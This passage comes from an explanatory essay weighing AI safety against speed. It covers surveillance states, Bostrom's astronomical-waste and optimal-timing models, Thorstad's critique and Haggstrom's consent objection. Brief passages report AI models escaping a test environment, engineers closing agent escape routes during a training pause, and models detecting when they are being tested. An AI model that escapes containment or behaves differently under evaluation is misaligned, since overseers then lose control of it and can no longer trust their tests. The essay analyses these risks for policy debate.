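Neither method addresses whether people agree to the use of their data. Foresight's developers used records with names removed, inside a secure NHS system, but doctors still objected to the purpose. Adjerid and colleagues' results suggest that asking patients for consent, and paying hospitals to do so, may improve access more than better mathematical methods of protecting privacy.

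### Could surveillance make a bad government permanent?

All the losses so far are recoverable. A regulator can lift a ban, and a health service can try again with a better opt-out. Privacy would matter much more to the long-term future if losing it could lead to an irreversible disaster. The most plausible such disaster is a government that uses AI to watch everyone and so can never be removed.

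Dictatorships often fall when discontented people discover how many others agree with them, or when insiders conspire. A government that could read every message and follow every movement might find the organisers before they could act together. Surveillance on that scale used to require too many people. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and some 189,000 informants in a country of 16 million, and still couldn't listen to everyone. AI can do the listening and reading with few staff, and unlike an informant it has no family or friends among the protesters. If such a government also faced no serious rival abroad, its rule could last indefinitely. That would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because most of humanity's potential would be gone. On this argument, societies should limit the collection of personal data now so that a future regime has fewer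 records to seize.

Some evidence supports the first step. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of local unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after protests, and places that had bought more had less unrest later. This shows an effect on local protests over a few years, but not that the technology could keep a regime in power through economic failure, a disputed succession or a lost war.

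East Germany also gives reason for doubt. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition in 1989, but the state still collapsed once the Soviet Union would not send troops and the leadership lost its nerve. Information helps a government only if people are willing to act on it. AI could weaken this check too, by replacing the police officers and soldiers who might refuse orders, but the danger would then come from automated force, which privacy rules would do little to limit.

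The argument also supports a different kind of privacy protection from the one most regulators enforce. GDPR doesn't cover national security, and a government set on total surveillance could repeal it or collect the data itself from cameras and phone networks. Limits on police and intelligence agencies, with courts strong enough to enforce them, address that danger more directly than requiring chatbots to get users' consent. Encryption and processing data on people's own devices also help, because they leave less data for anyone to seize.

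Suppose the chance of a permanent surveillance state is 1%, and privacy protection would cut it by a tenth, to 0.9%. P, the chance of avoiding irreversible loss, would then rise from 0.900 to 0.901. By the formula in the first section, that would justify about 40 days of delay if V falls by 1% a year, or eight days if it falls by 5%. Someone who puts the chance of a permanent surveillance state at 10% could justify about ten times as much delay. These probabilities are guesses, and there is far less research on this risk than on the loss of control over AI.

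Less privacy could even raise P in some cases. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that if a technology ever let small groups cause mass destruction cheaply, civilisation might survive only with very intrusive surveillance. Privacy and safety already conflict in a milder way, since AI developers read suspicious conversations to catch people who want help with weapons or hacking. Banning all such monitoring would protect dissidents, but also the people developers are trying to catch. Developers can reduce this conflict, but not remove it, by having software flag a few conversations for human review and quickly deleting the rest.

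## Does the long-term future favour safety over speed?

In the first section's example, raising the chance of avoiding irreversible loss (P) from 0.90 to 0.92 justified about 2.2 years of delay if the value of the benefits (V) fell by 1% a year. On the impersonal view, which counts everyone who may ever live, V could fall so slowly that the same gain in safety would justify a delay of millions of years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for this long before today's AI models existed.

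### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins by arguing that delaying space settlement loses an enormous number of potential lives. An advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10^13 stars. If 10^10 people could live around an average star, 10^23 could live there at once. If each life lasts about a century, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom's estimate rises to about 10^29 lives a second if people are simulated on computers powered by the stars.

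Someone who wants as many good lives as possible therefore seems to have every reason to hurry. Bostrom concludes the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can bring settlement forward or put it back by only years or decades. An existential catastrophe would lose the whole future. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For a future of a billion years, the arithmetic is

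0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

A rise of one percentage point in the chance of having that future adds an expected 10 million years. A delay would have to last slightly longer than 10 million years to cancel this gain, because a delay takes nothing away if humanity dies out anyway. If the chance of survival starts at 90%, the break-even delay is about 11 million years.

In the first section's formula, V now falls by only a billionth for each year of delay, so raising P from 0.90 to 0.92 justifies a delay of about 22 million years. OpenAI's two training pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, would have been worthwhile if they had raised P by just one ten-billionth.

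The argument assumes that future lives will be worth living, that additional good lives make the world better, and that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs. Bostrom says his conclusion would still hold with some discounting of future welfare, but only if the rate were very low. A rate of 1% a year brings the justified delay back to 2.2 years. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, rejects such discounting and notes that people in experiments hardly care about the timing of benefits to others.

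Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that a much broader range of moral views gives priority to the far future. The person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's conclusion. He wrote in 2003 that people who hold this view would have to balance safety against speed, and he considered the view again in his 2026 paper.

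### Arriving sooner or going somewhere else

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, distinguishes speeding up the world's development from changing its long-term trajectory. Edison mainly sped up development, because someone else would have invented the light bulb later if he had not. The men who wrote the American constitution changed the trajectory, because they could easily have written a different document that later generations would also have found hard to change.

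Most of the benefits that advocates of speed want from AI would arrive eventually, and moving faster would only bring them sooner. Curing cancer five years earlier would save people who would otherwise have died in those years, but people in the year 3000 would have the cure either way. The same reasoning makes many losses look small. Forty years of slow progress in nuclear power led to many deaths, but forty years is a tiny part of a billion-year future.

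Beckstead uses the distinction to amend Bostrom's argument. Extinction is an extreme change of trajectory, but values, social norms and political systems might also last for a very long time, and improving them could matter as much as reducing existential risk. Bostrom replied that being stuck permanently in a very bad state already counts as an existential catastrophe, and that good civilisations might all end up in much the same place. If they do not, it matters a great deal who controls powerful AI and what values they give it, even if humanity is certain to survive.

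Ord puts the distinction into mathematics. He plots the value of humanity's existence year by year, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Advancing all progress by a time δ shifts the curve to the left. If humanity's end date stays fixed, the gain is approximately

(value per year at the end − value per year now) × δ

Suppose humanity lasts another million years at ten times today's yearly value. Advancing progress by one year replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the later level, a gain worth nine years at today's level. Reducing the risk of imminent extinction by one percentage point gains the equivalent of 100,000 such years. We would have to advance progress by about 11,000 years to do as much good, and Ord thinks advancing it by even one year might take a year's work by everyone alive.

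Faster progress brings no gain if it also makes humanity end sooner, as it would if people were going to invent something that killed them all. Humanity then loses a year at today's level and gets nothing in return. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. The essay leaves open which kind of end is more likely.

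An advocate of speed could answer that AI will permanently raise the rate of progress, so the gain would keep growing for as long as humanity lasts. Ord accepts that this kind of speed-up may be possible. But if somebody will develop the technology eventually, developing it now only makes the faster progress start earlier. Eventual development seems likely, because several companies and countries are working on advanced AI.

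### Is the far future too uncertain to guide policy?

Some people who favour accelerating AI accept that future lives matter as much as present ones, but object that nobody can predict how today's choices will affect the distant future. They argue that getting medical advances sooner would clearly prevent many deaths, while the long-term gains from delay are small and speculative. They would therefore accept a delay only with a strong, concrete justification.

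Ord replies that the effects of most events may fade, but nobody could recover from extinction. It could also happen in our own time, and people could prevent it. Policymakers therefore need to know whether a measure makes extinction less likely in the next few decades, and to believe that the future is likely to be good overall. They don't need to predict what life will be like in a million years.

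This argument supports reducing existential risk in general better than it supports any particular delay. If a slowdown is as likely to lower P as to raise it, the length of the future is no reason to choose it. OpenAI's second training pause had a fairly concrete justification, since engineers used it to find and close ways for agents to escape. A pause with no plan for using the time would be much harder to defend. The critics are right to demand a concrete justification, but on the impersonal view, anyone defending a delay has to show that it would raise P, and its length hardly matters.

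Another difficulty arises if safety work has only a very small effect on P. Bostrom holds that even the slightest effect on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on its timing, so a one-in-a-trillion improvement could seem to justify huge sacrifices today. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, discusses an extreme version in which any chance of an infinitely good outcome beats any chance of a finite one. He finds that rejecting this view conflicts with other principles that seem obvious, and offers no solution except to use those principles "tastefully". The difficulty is much less serious if safety work can raise P by a whole percentage point, so the size of the effect is still worth estimating.

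Another objection is that an AI takeover might not destroy the value of the future. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would still exist if AI systems replaced humans. If those systems had good lives, the loss might be small from an impartial point of view. Beckstead also counts any valuable successors as part of humanity. People who favour acceleration say there is equally little evidence that AI systems would have worse values than humans or better ones.

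That ignorance is a reason to wait, if time would reduce it and waiting creates no other danger. If humans learned in a century that AI successors would do better, they could still hand over to them, but they couldn't reverse a mistake that had made them extinct. On Bostrom's figures, waiting a century would lose only one ten-millionth of the future.

### What if the danger never ends?

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the assumption that humanity will have a long future if it survives the present danger. He argues that if extinction risk stays high in later centuries, reducing it now achieves little, because something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards.

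His simplest model gives every period the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% every year. The expected future is then 99 years. Eliminating this year's risk would raise it to only 100 years, because the risk would return next year. Halving this year's risk would add half a year, whether the annual risk was 1% or 20%.

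Now suppose that the risk stays at 1% for 50 years and then falls to one in a million. That is roughly Ord's estimate of the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids. The expected future is now about 605,000 years, and removing this year's risk gains about 6,100 of them. The gain also depends on how long the danger lasts and how far the risk then falls:

| How long the yearly risk stays at 1% | Gain if it then falls to one in a million | Gain if it then falls to one in a thousand |
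|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 6,100 years | 6.5 years |
| 200 years | 1,350 years | 2.2 years |
| 500 years | 67 years | 1.1 years |
| Forever | 1 year | 1 year |

Safety work is worth thousands of years only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a lot on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

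Bostrom's defenders could reply that later years will be far more valuable than this one, a possibility Thorstad also considers. If settlers spread through space in every direction, value might grow with the cube of time. Cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth, for one century, would then add as much value as about 60 centuries at today's level. This gain is large, but far smaller than Bostrom's figures suggest.

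Growth in value affects the choice between safety and speed less than the length of the future does. If later years are a trillion times as good as this one, losing one to delay is a trillion times as bad, so the scale largely cancels out. But if the risk is always 1% a year, each year of delay adds a 1% chance that nobody will be left to enjoy the benefits. Raising the chance of surviving AI's arrival from 0.90 to 0.92 then justifies 2.2 years of delay, as in the original example, instead of 22 million.

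### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

The impersonal case for accepting very long delays therefore depends on what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a dangerous period that ends. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting one. He finds that Sagan and Ord, who hope humanity will become wiser, give few details of how this would reduce the risk enough. Uniting all countries wouldn't reduce it enough either. India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so each would be protecting fewer than seven times as many people as it does now, which wouldn't make it care enough about existential risk to reduce it a thousandfold. Thorstad is also sceptical of growth models in which societies become safer because they grow richer and spend more on safety.

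Moving to other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but the larger dangers are man-made. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in 10,000 from natural causes and one in six overall. An engineered virus could travel to Mars with the settlers, and a hostile superintelligence could probably reach them too. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they are many millennia in the future.

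Thorstad leaves out the important possibility that AI itself could end the danger. A superintelligence with the right aims might be able to prevent wars, pandemics and the creation of hostile AI for as long as it existed. If so, whether humanity has a long future depends on how the arrival of AI goes, and extra safety at that moment is very valuable. But a system with that much power could also keep a tyranny in place permanently, and nobody has shown that it would reduce the yearly risk to anything like one in a million.

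People can value safety highly without being sure that the danger is temporary. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table and a 90% chance to a constant 1% risk should expect to gain about 610 years from removing this year's risk. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that three common errors inflate such calculations, so the true figure may be lower. His objections greatly reduce the value of safety work, but anyone who thinks the danger could well be temporary still has a strong reason to do it.

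### Dangers that continue during a delay

The impersonal view favours whatever raises P the most, which could sometimes be speed. If advanced AI would help people prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, postponing it would leave them exposed to those dangers for longer. Ord suggests that advancing progress might do good by skipping some of the risk in the period it cuts out.

Suppose dangers other than AI pose an annual existential risk of b, and advanced AI would end them. Each year of delay then shrinks the expected benefit by a fraction b, so the first section's formula for the justified delay applies with b in place of d, the yearly fall in V. If the other dangers were only natural ones, at one in a million a year, raising the chance of surviving AI's arrival from 0.90 to 0.92 would justify about 22,000 years of delay. Including human-made dangers makes the justified delay much shorter.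 In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk from AI this century at about one in ten, which leaves roughly 7% for everything else if the total is one in six. At that rate, a little under 0.08% a year, the same improvement would justify about 29 years of delay. If delay raised the chance of surviving AI by only a tenth of a percentage point, about 17 months would be justified.

On these estimates, the risk from other dangers limits how long a delay is worthwhile far more than the loss of distant stars does. Even so, 29 years is much longer than any pause so far, and would allow the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants. The estimates are one philosopher's judgement, and the calculation favours speed by assuming that AI would end every other danger. More capable models could make it easier to engineer a pandemic. Governments can also reduce some of these risks without advanced AI,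 for example by preparing for pandemics. Forethought adds that there was little natural extinction risk for progress to remove, and that progress appears to be creating larger man-made risks.

A delay could also lower P if it became permanent. If humanity never developed the technology to leave Earth, it would lose most of its potential even if it survived. A slowdown that raised the chance of surviving AI from 0.90 to 0.92 would do more harm than good if it had a 3% chance of becoming a permanent halt. The funding collapse that wolajacy fears, or a ban, would have to last almost forever to matter this much. Unlike extinction, which is permanent once it happens, a ban would last only as long as every later government kept it in place.

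Delaying AI without making it safer would not raise P. AI would be just as dangerous when it arrived, and humanity would have had to survive other dangers for longer.

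## What does delay cost people who are alive today?

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cure disease and ageing has to count most of these deaths as a consequence of building it later. These deaths matter little compared with a future of a billion years, but they matter far more on the person-affecting view, which focuses on people alive today, because a delay of 20 years would last the rest of many of their lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how long people alive today should want to wait. His answers mostly range from no wait to a few years, whereas in *Astronomical Waste* he had argued that one percentage point of safety was worth a delay of 10 million years.

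Whether a year's delay saves lives overall depends on both how many people die during that year and how much safer the delay makes AI. About 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, or about 0.75%. A year's delay that lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point would save an expected 82 million lives and lose at most 62 million.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

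Bostrom compares the AI race to a heart operation, rather than to Russian roulette as its critics often do. The patient may die during surgery, but without it a small daily risk of death keeps adding up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

His simplest model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. He gives the average person 40 more years without it, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills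 everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

People who wanted only to maximise their expected years of life would accept any risk up to 97%. If superintelligence raised their remaining years from 40 to just 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general condition also allows for better lives. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

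x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

When the death rate is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the extra centuries already outweigh almost everything else. If the launch added only 20 years, the same improvement in quality would raise the limit from 33% to 67%.

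### How long is it worth waiting?

Most people who favour delay want a later and safer launch rather than none at all. The following arithmetic simplifies Bostrom's timing model and does not appear in his paper.

Suppose that people alive today die at a rate m of 2.5% a year, which matches the 40 remaining years. A launch today would kill everyone with a probability p₀ of 50%, and safety research lowers that risk continuously at a rate g. A person gains only if they live until the launch and the launch goes well. After t years, the chance of both is

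e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀ × e^(−gt))

The first factor shrinks as people die, and the second grows as the technology becomes safer. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as the second grows faster, in proportion, than the first shrinks. If p is the risk that remains, the best time to launch is when

g × p / (1 − p) = m

With g at 10%, waiting at first improves the odds of a good launch by 10% a year and costs 2.5% a year in deaths. The gain falls as the risk does. After about nine years the risk is down to 20%, and the gain and the cost are equal. The wait is

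t = (1/g) × ln(p₀ × (m + g) / m)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

| Rate at which the risk falls | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | None | 50% | 50% |
| 3% a year | 3.2 years | 45% | Just over 50% |
| 10% a year | 9.2 years | 20% | 64% |
| 50% a year | 4.7 years | 5% | 85% |

An early launch is better when safety progress is either slow or fast. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the deaths during each year of waiting outweigh the small gain in safety. If it falls by 50% a year, most of the danger is gone within a few years, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest worthwhile wait in this example is a little over nine years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

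Bostrom credits Binder, who published a model with the same kind of condition in 2021. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional improvement in safety equals the background hazard. The answer depends on whether that hazard is individuals' risk of death or humanity's existential risk. By Ord's estimates in the last section, the existential risk from dangers other than AI is a little under 0.08% a year. If that figure replaces the 2.5% death rate, and the risk from AI still starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait about 41 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%.

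Someone who cared only about their own survival would launch after nine years, at a risk of 20%. A head of government or a company founder might think this way. Safety research could even be dangerous if it lowered the risk enough for such a person to launch, but not enough to make the launch worth the risk for humanity.

Bostrom's full model also counts the years people live before the launch and the deaths after it. In the formula for the wait, this only replaces the m below the line with m₀ − m₁. He measures safety progress by how much of the risk disappears each year, so 50% means that the risk halves. These are some of his results:

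| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

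The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31, but the paper's formula gives 31, so 14.3 is probably an error. With either figure, long waits make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow but not useless.

The constant death rate biases these results towards speed. About 0.75% of people die each year, less than a third of the 2.5% in the model. Most people die in old age, so the average death is decades away, but a constant rate puts too many deaths in the first few years. The rate for people alive today will rise as they age, but even at 1% a year, the best wait in the simplified example would be 17 years instead of nine.

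### Impatience and caution

Many people value a benefit less the later it comes. If future years of life are discounted at 3% a year, the 40 remaining years are worth about 18 years and the 1,400 years only about 33. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never then falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure applies only if people value a year of life centuries from now as much as next year.

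Impatience is a reason to wait, because a person who discounts future years has less to gain from extra centuries of life and nearly as much to lose from dying soon. By Bostrom's calculation, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. If safety research halves the risk every year, discounting hardly matters, because the best wait is short anyway.

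The effect can reverse if superintelligence would make life much better, since an impatient person would want those better years soon. At a 3% discount rate, with a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 11.3 years. It drops to 6.7 years if life after the launch is twice as good, and to 4.1 if it is ten times as good. Even larger improvements hardly shorten it further. A short delay is still worthwhile, however good the new life would be, if it makes people much more likely to reach it.

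People are also cautious about gambling with their lives, and few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Bostrom models this by raising the number of quality-adjusted, discounted years to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Someone with this preference would want about a 60% chance of winning before taking the bet. In the example where life becomes twice as good, this caution raises the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, but people would still launch at a risk of almost 21%. Such estimates come from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they hold for lives of many centuries.

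### A pause once the system exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how a superintelligent one will work. Once they have one, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own research. Bostrom expects safety research to advance rapidly at that point, then slow down as the easier problems are solved.

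In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. Nearly half of the original risk is gone within 16 months. If the system were ready today, the best pause would be under four months at an initial risk of 5%, 16 months at 20% or 50%, and more than six years at 80%.

The burst also gives people a reason to hurry beforehand. Bostrom sums up this approach of hurrying first and pausing later as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and safety research lowers the risk by only 5% a year until then. He calculates that if developers could skip those five years, they should do so at an initial risk of 20% or 50%, and then still pause for 16 months.

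This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes but doesn't measure. OpenAI's second training pause supports the assumption a little, because engineers found and closed several escape routes in 11 days. But finding a hole in a computer system is easier than establishing that a superintelligence has the right aims. The plan also requires developers to keep the finished system contained while they study it. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July, so some of the danger may begin before anyone decides to launch. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but thinks his reasoning would still apply.

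A pause is more useful if test results can change the decision. In another version of the model, the new system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. If the first test happened immediately, a pass would lower the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. Developers can therefore launch sooner after a run of good results and keep working after bad ones.

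In Bostrom's eight scenarios, such tests shorten or lengthen the average wait by up to two years. They leave people better off in every scenario, but by at most 4%. The tests he models are infrequent and crude, so better ones might help more. Tests have no value if developers ignore the results. They may also mislead if an AI model can detect them, and Bengio and colleagues report that current models increasingly can.

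The harm a pause does to people alive today also depends on how death rates change during it. Near-superintelligent systems could make it easier to build biological weapons or start a war, which would be a reason to keep the pause short. A treatment for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would be a reason to wait much longer. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then carry a lower risk of death for them than a ten-year delay does now.

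Rodriguez pointed out that medicine has barely begun to use existing AI models. If those models helped researchers slow ageing, people alive today could gain extra years and wait longer for a safer superintelligence. Bostrom treats this as a variation on his main model, but it could be a policy. He doubts that near-superintelligent systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and take years to reach most of the world.

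### Old and young

People of different ages should want different launch dates. In the simplified example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another ten years has no reason to wait, while someone who expects to live another 60 years should prefer to wait about 12.5 years.

People who are seriously ill, poor or unhappy have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom therefore argues that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst-off should bring the launch forward. Although poor countries have younger populations, he finds that their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait.

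One objection is that people over 70 have already had a full life, so society should give priority to the young, who could lose most of theirs. Bostrom rejects this view, though he accepts that it would justify a significantly longer wait. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

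Concern for relatives probably doesn't favor either an earlier or a later launch, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to launch sooner to save their grandparents.

### How a pause can backfire

The timing model assumes a single person could set the launch date. In practice nobody controls it, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

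A pause might come too early, and people would then decide it had been pointless and refuse another when it mattered. Badly written rules could produce paperwork that slowed useful products without reducing the serious risks. Developers might move to less careful countries or work in secret. If the rules exempted national security, more of the work could shift to the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

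Strict enforcement has its own dangers. A government would need extensive powers to stop all AI development, and those powers might outlast the emergency. A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Leaders who are neither old nor ill could keep finding reasons to put off the launch, and so could their successors.

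If companies kept improving chips and algorithms during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended, and people would have had less time to adapt to weaker systems. A pause would also expose people for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced, including those from existing AI. It could even cause a recession that made people more hostile to one another.

The campaign could do damage even if it failed. Some supporters might turn to violence, and attitudes to AI could become too polarised for sensible regulation. Companies might unite against safety researchers. If no disaster followed, people could stop listening to later warnings. Drawing attention to AI's strategic importance could also intensify the race between countries.

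Bostrom gives no probabilities for the dangers he lists, and they can't all happen at once. If developers keep working in secret, for instance, the pause hasn't permanently halted AI. He also concedes that a failed campaign could increase funding for safety research. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 ended within weeks without becoming a ban, though they were much smaller than the measures he has in mind. The list is therefore a stronger argument against a long or poorly designed moratorium than against a short pause with a clear purpose.

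He draws a similar distinction. He most favours a leading developer using some of its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more of the dangers above, especially if it results from a popular movement against AI. A global ban might avoid the shift to military work, but is the most likely to become permanent. He is more open to a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify compliance.

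### The objection from a footnote

The model's 97% limit provoked strong objections. One uses a footnote where Bostrom says that the risk of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the simplest model gives two choices the same score. In the first, superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. In the second, it certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second choice monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the survivors in the second could rebuild.

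The objection also applies to the timing model at lower levels of risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's formula puts the launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. By the same reasoning, launching then is as bad as killing almost a third of humanity to benefit the rest.

Bostrom replied to readers that he had not meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. His simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models include some of the factors it omits. He also argued that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are equal. Many people also care about unequal outcomes, such as most people dying while a few live immensely long lives.

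His first point is fair, because a gain in life expectancy isn't enough to justify a policy. The second is weaker for the people who decide on the launch, because they would knowingly expose everyone else to the risk, which is more than letting technology advance.

### Consent and the wish for humanity to continue

Haggstrom has long admired Bostrom's earlier work on existential risk, but he attacks this paper in *Full speed ahead!*. He says most people do not think only about how long and how well they will live. He expects that most, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95% or even 1%.

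He cites the cases in which launching immediately is best at a 95% risk. Without discounting, this happens only if safety research makes no progress, so waiting gains nothing. Even progress of 0.1% a year would justify waiting about 17 years.

Haggstrom's point about consent doesn't depend on any of the figures. He thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. The comparison with surgery supports Haggstrom, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation would clearly increase life expectancy. Developers probably don't have majority consent now, at least in the United States, where most people in the September poll wanted an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. A majority vote would still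 be hard on people who are dying and would gladly take the risk.

Many people alive today also want humanity to continue after they die. A person-affecting view could count this as one of their interests, but Bostrom's model counts only the length and quality of their own lives. Suppose someone cares as much about humanity's survival as about their own chance of living for 1,400 years. If delay didn't endanger humanity, the best wait in the simplified example would rise from nine years to about 17, and the risk at launch would fall from 20% to 9%. For someone who cared a tenth as much about humanity's survival, the best wait would be about ten years.

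Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes, but thinks they should be discussed under the impersonal view. He also notes that governments spend far more on current citizens than on the distant future, and often leave debts to later generations. But people can care less about future generations and still care whether there will be any. The model assumes that they don't care whether there will be any, which few voters or politicians would accept.

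### Would people really live for 1,400 years?

The figure of 1,400 years assumes that superintelligence defeats ageing, that the treatments reach everyone and that no war or other disaster raises the death rate for many centuries. Bostrom calls it conservative because better technology could also prevent accidents and infections. But even a superintelligence might find ageing very hard to reverse, and the owners of the technology might not share it. Shorter lives lower the acceptable risk and lengthen the wait:

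| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait, if a 50% risk falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 11.2 years |
| 100 years | 60% | 13.9 years |
| 60 years | 33% | 19.5 years |

The first and last limits and the 9.4-year wait are Bostrom's. The other figures come from applying his formulas to different lifespans. Doubt about ageing research weakens the case for speed but does not remove it. Even with only a 10% chance of living for 1,400 years and no gain otherwise, the average would be 176 years and the highest acceptable risk 77%. Discounting at 3% a year has a larger effect.

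Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. But the model also leaves out the possibility that survivors would live under a permanent dictatorship or suffer something worse than death. Including these outcomes would favour more caution.

### What the paper sets aside

Bostrom writes in a note at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but left it for future work that "might never get done". Haggstrom isn't satisfied, and worries that policymakers will remember the case for speed while Bostrom can always say he was only exploring one moral view. The paper says that its analysis supports no particular policy by itself, but it also says without qualification that surgery is the right comparison. That is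 true only if the death of every patient at once is no worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

In his replies to readers, Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He sees it as one part of a more plausible combination of views, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. The implications differ widely. In the simplified model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is nine years for people who want to live longer and 41 years for humanity's survival. If the risk starts at 5%, people who care only about their own lives have no reason to wait, but waiting 18 years would still give humanity the best chance of survival.

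## How much growth is worth giving up for safety?

Bostrom's timing model measures the benefits of superintelligence mainly in years of life. Economists also count what people consume in those years, and ask how much consumption is worth giving up to make AI safer. The answer depends heavily on how much a rich person benefits from becoming richer.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that, each year it runs, raises consumption per person by a fraction g but has a chance h of causing human extinction. Society chooses how long to run it. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption forever.

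To compare growth with the risk of death, Jones needs the value of a year of life. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which comes to $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. If v stands for this ratio, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

h × v ≤ g

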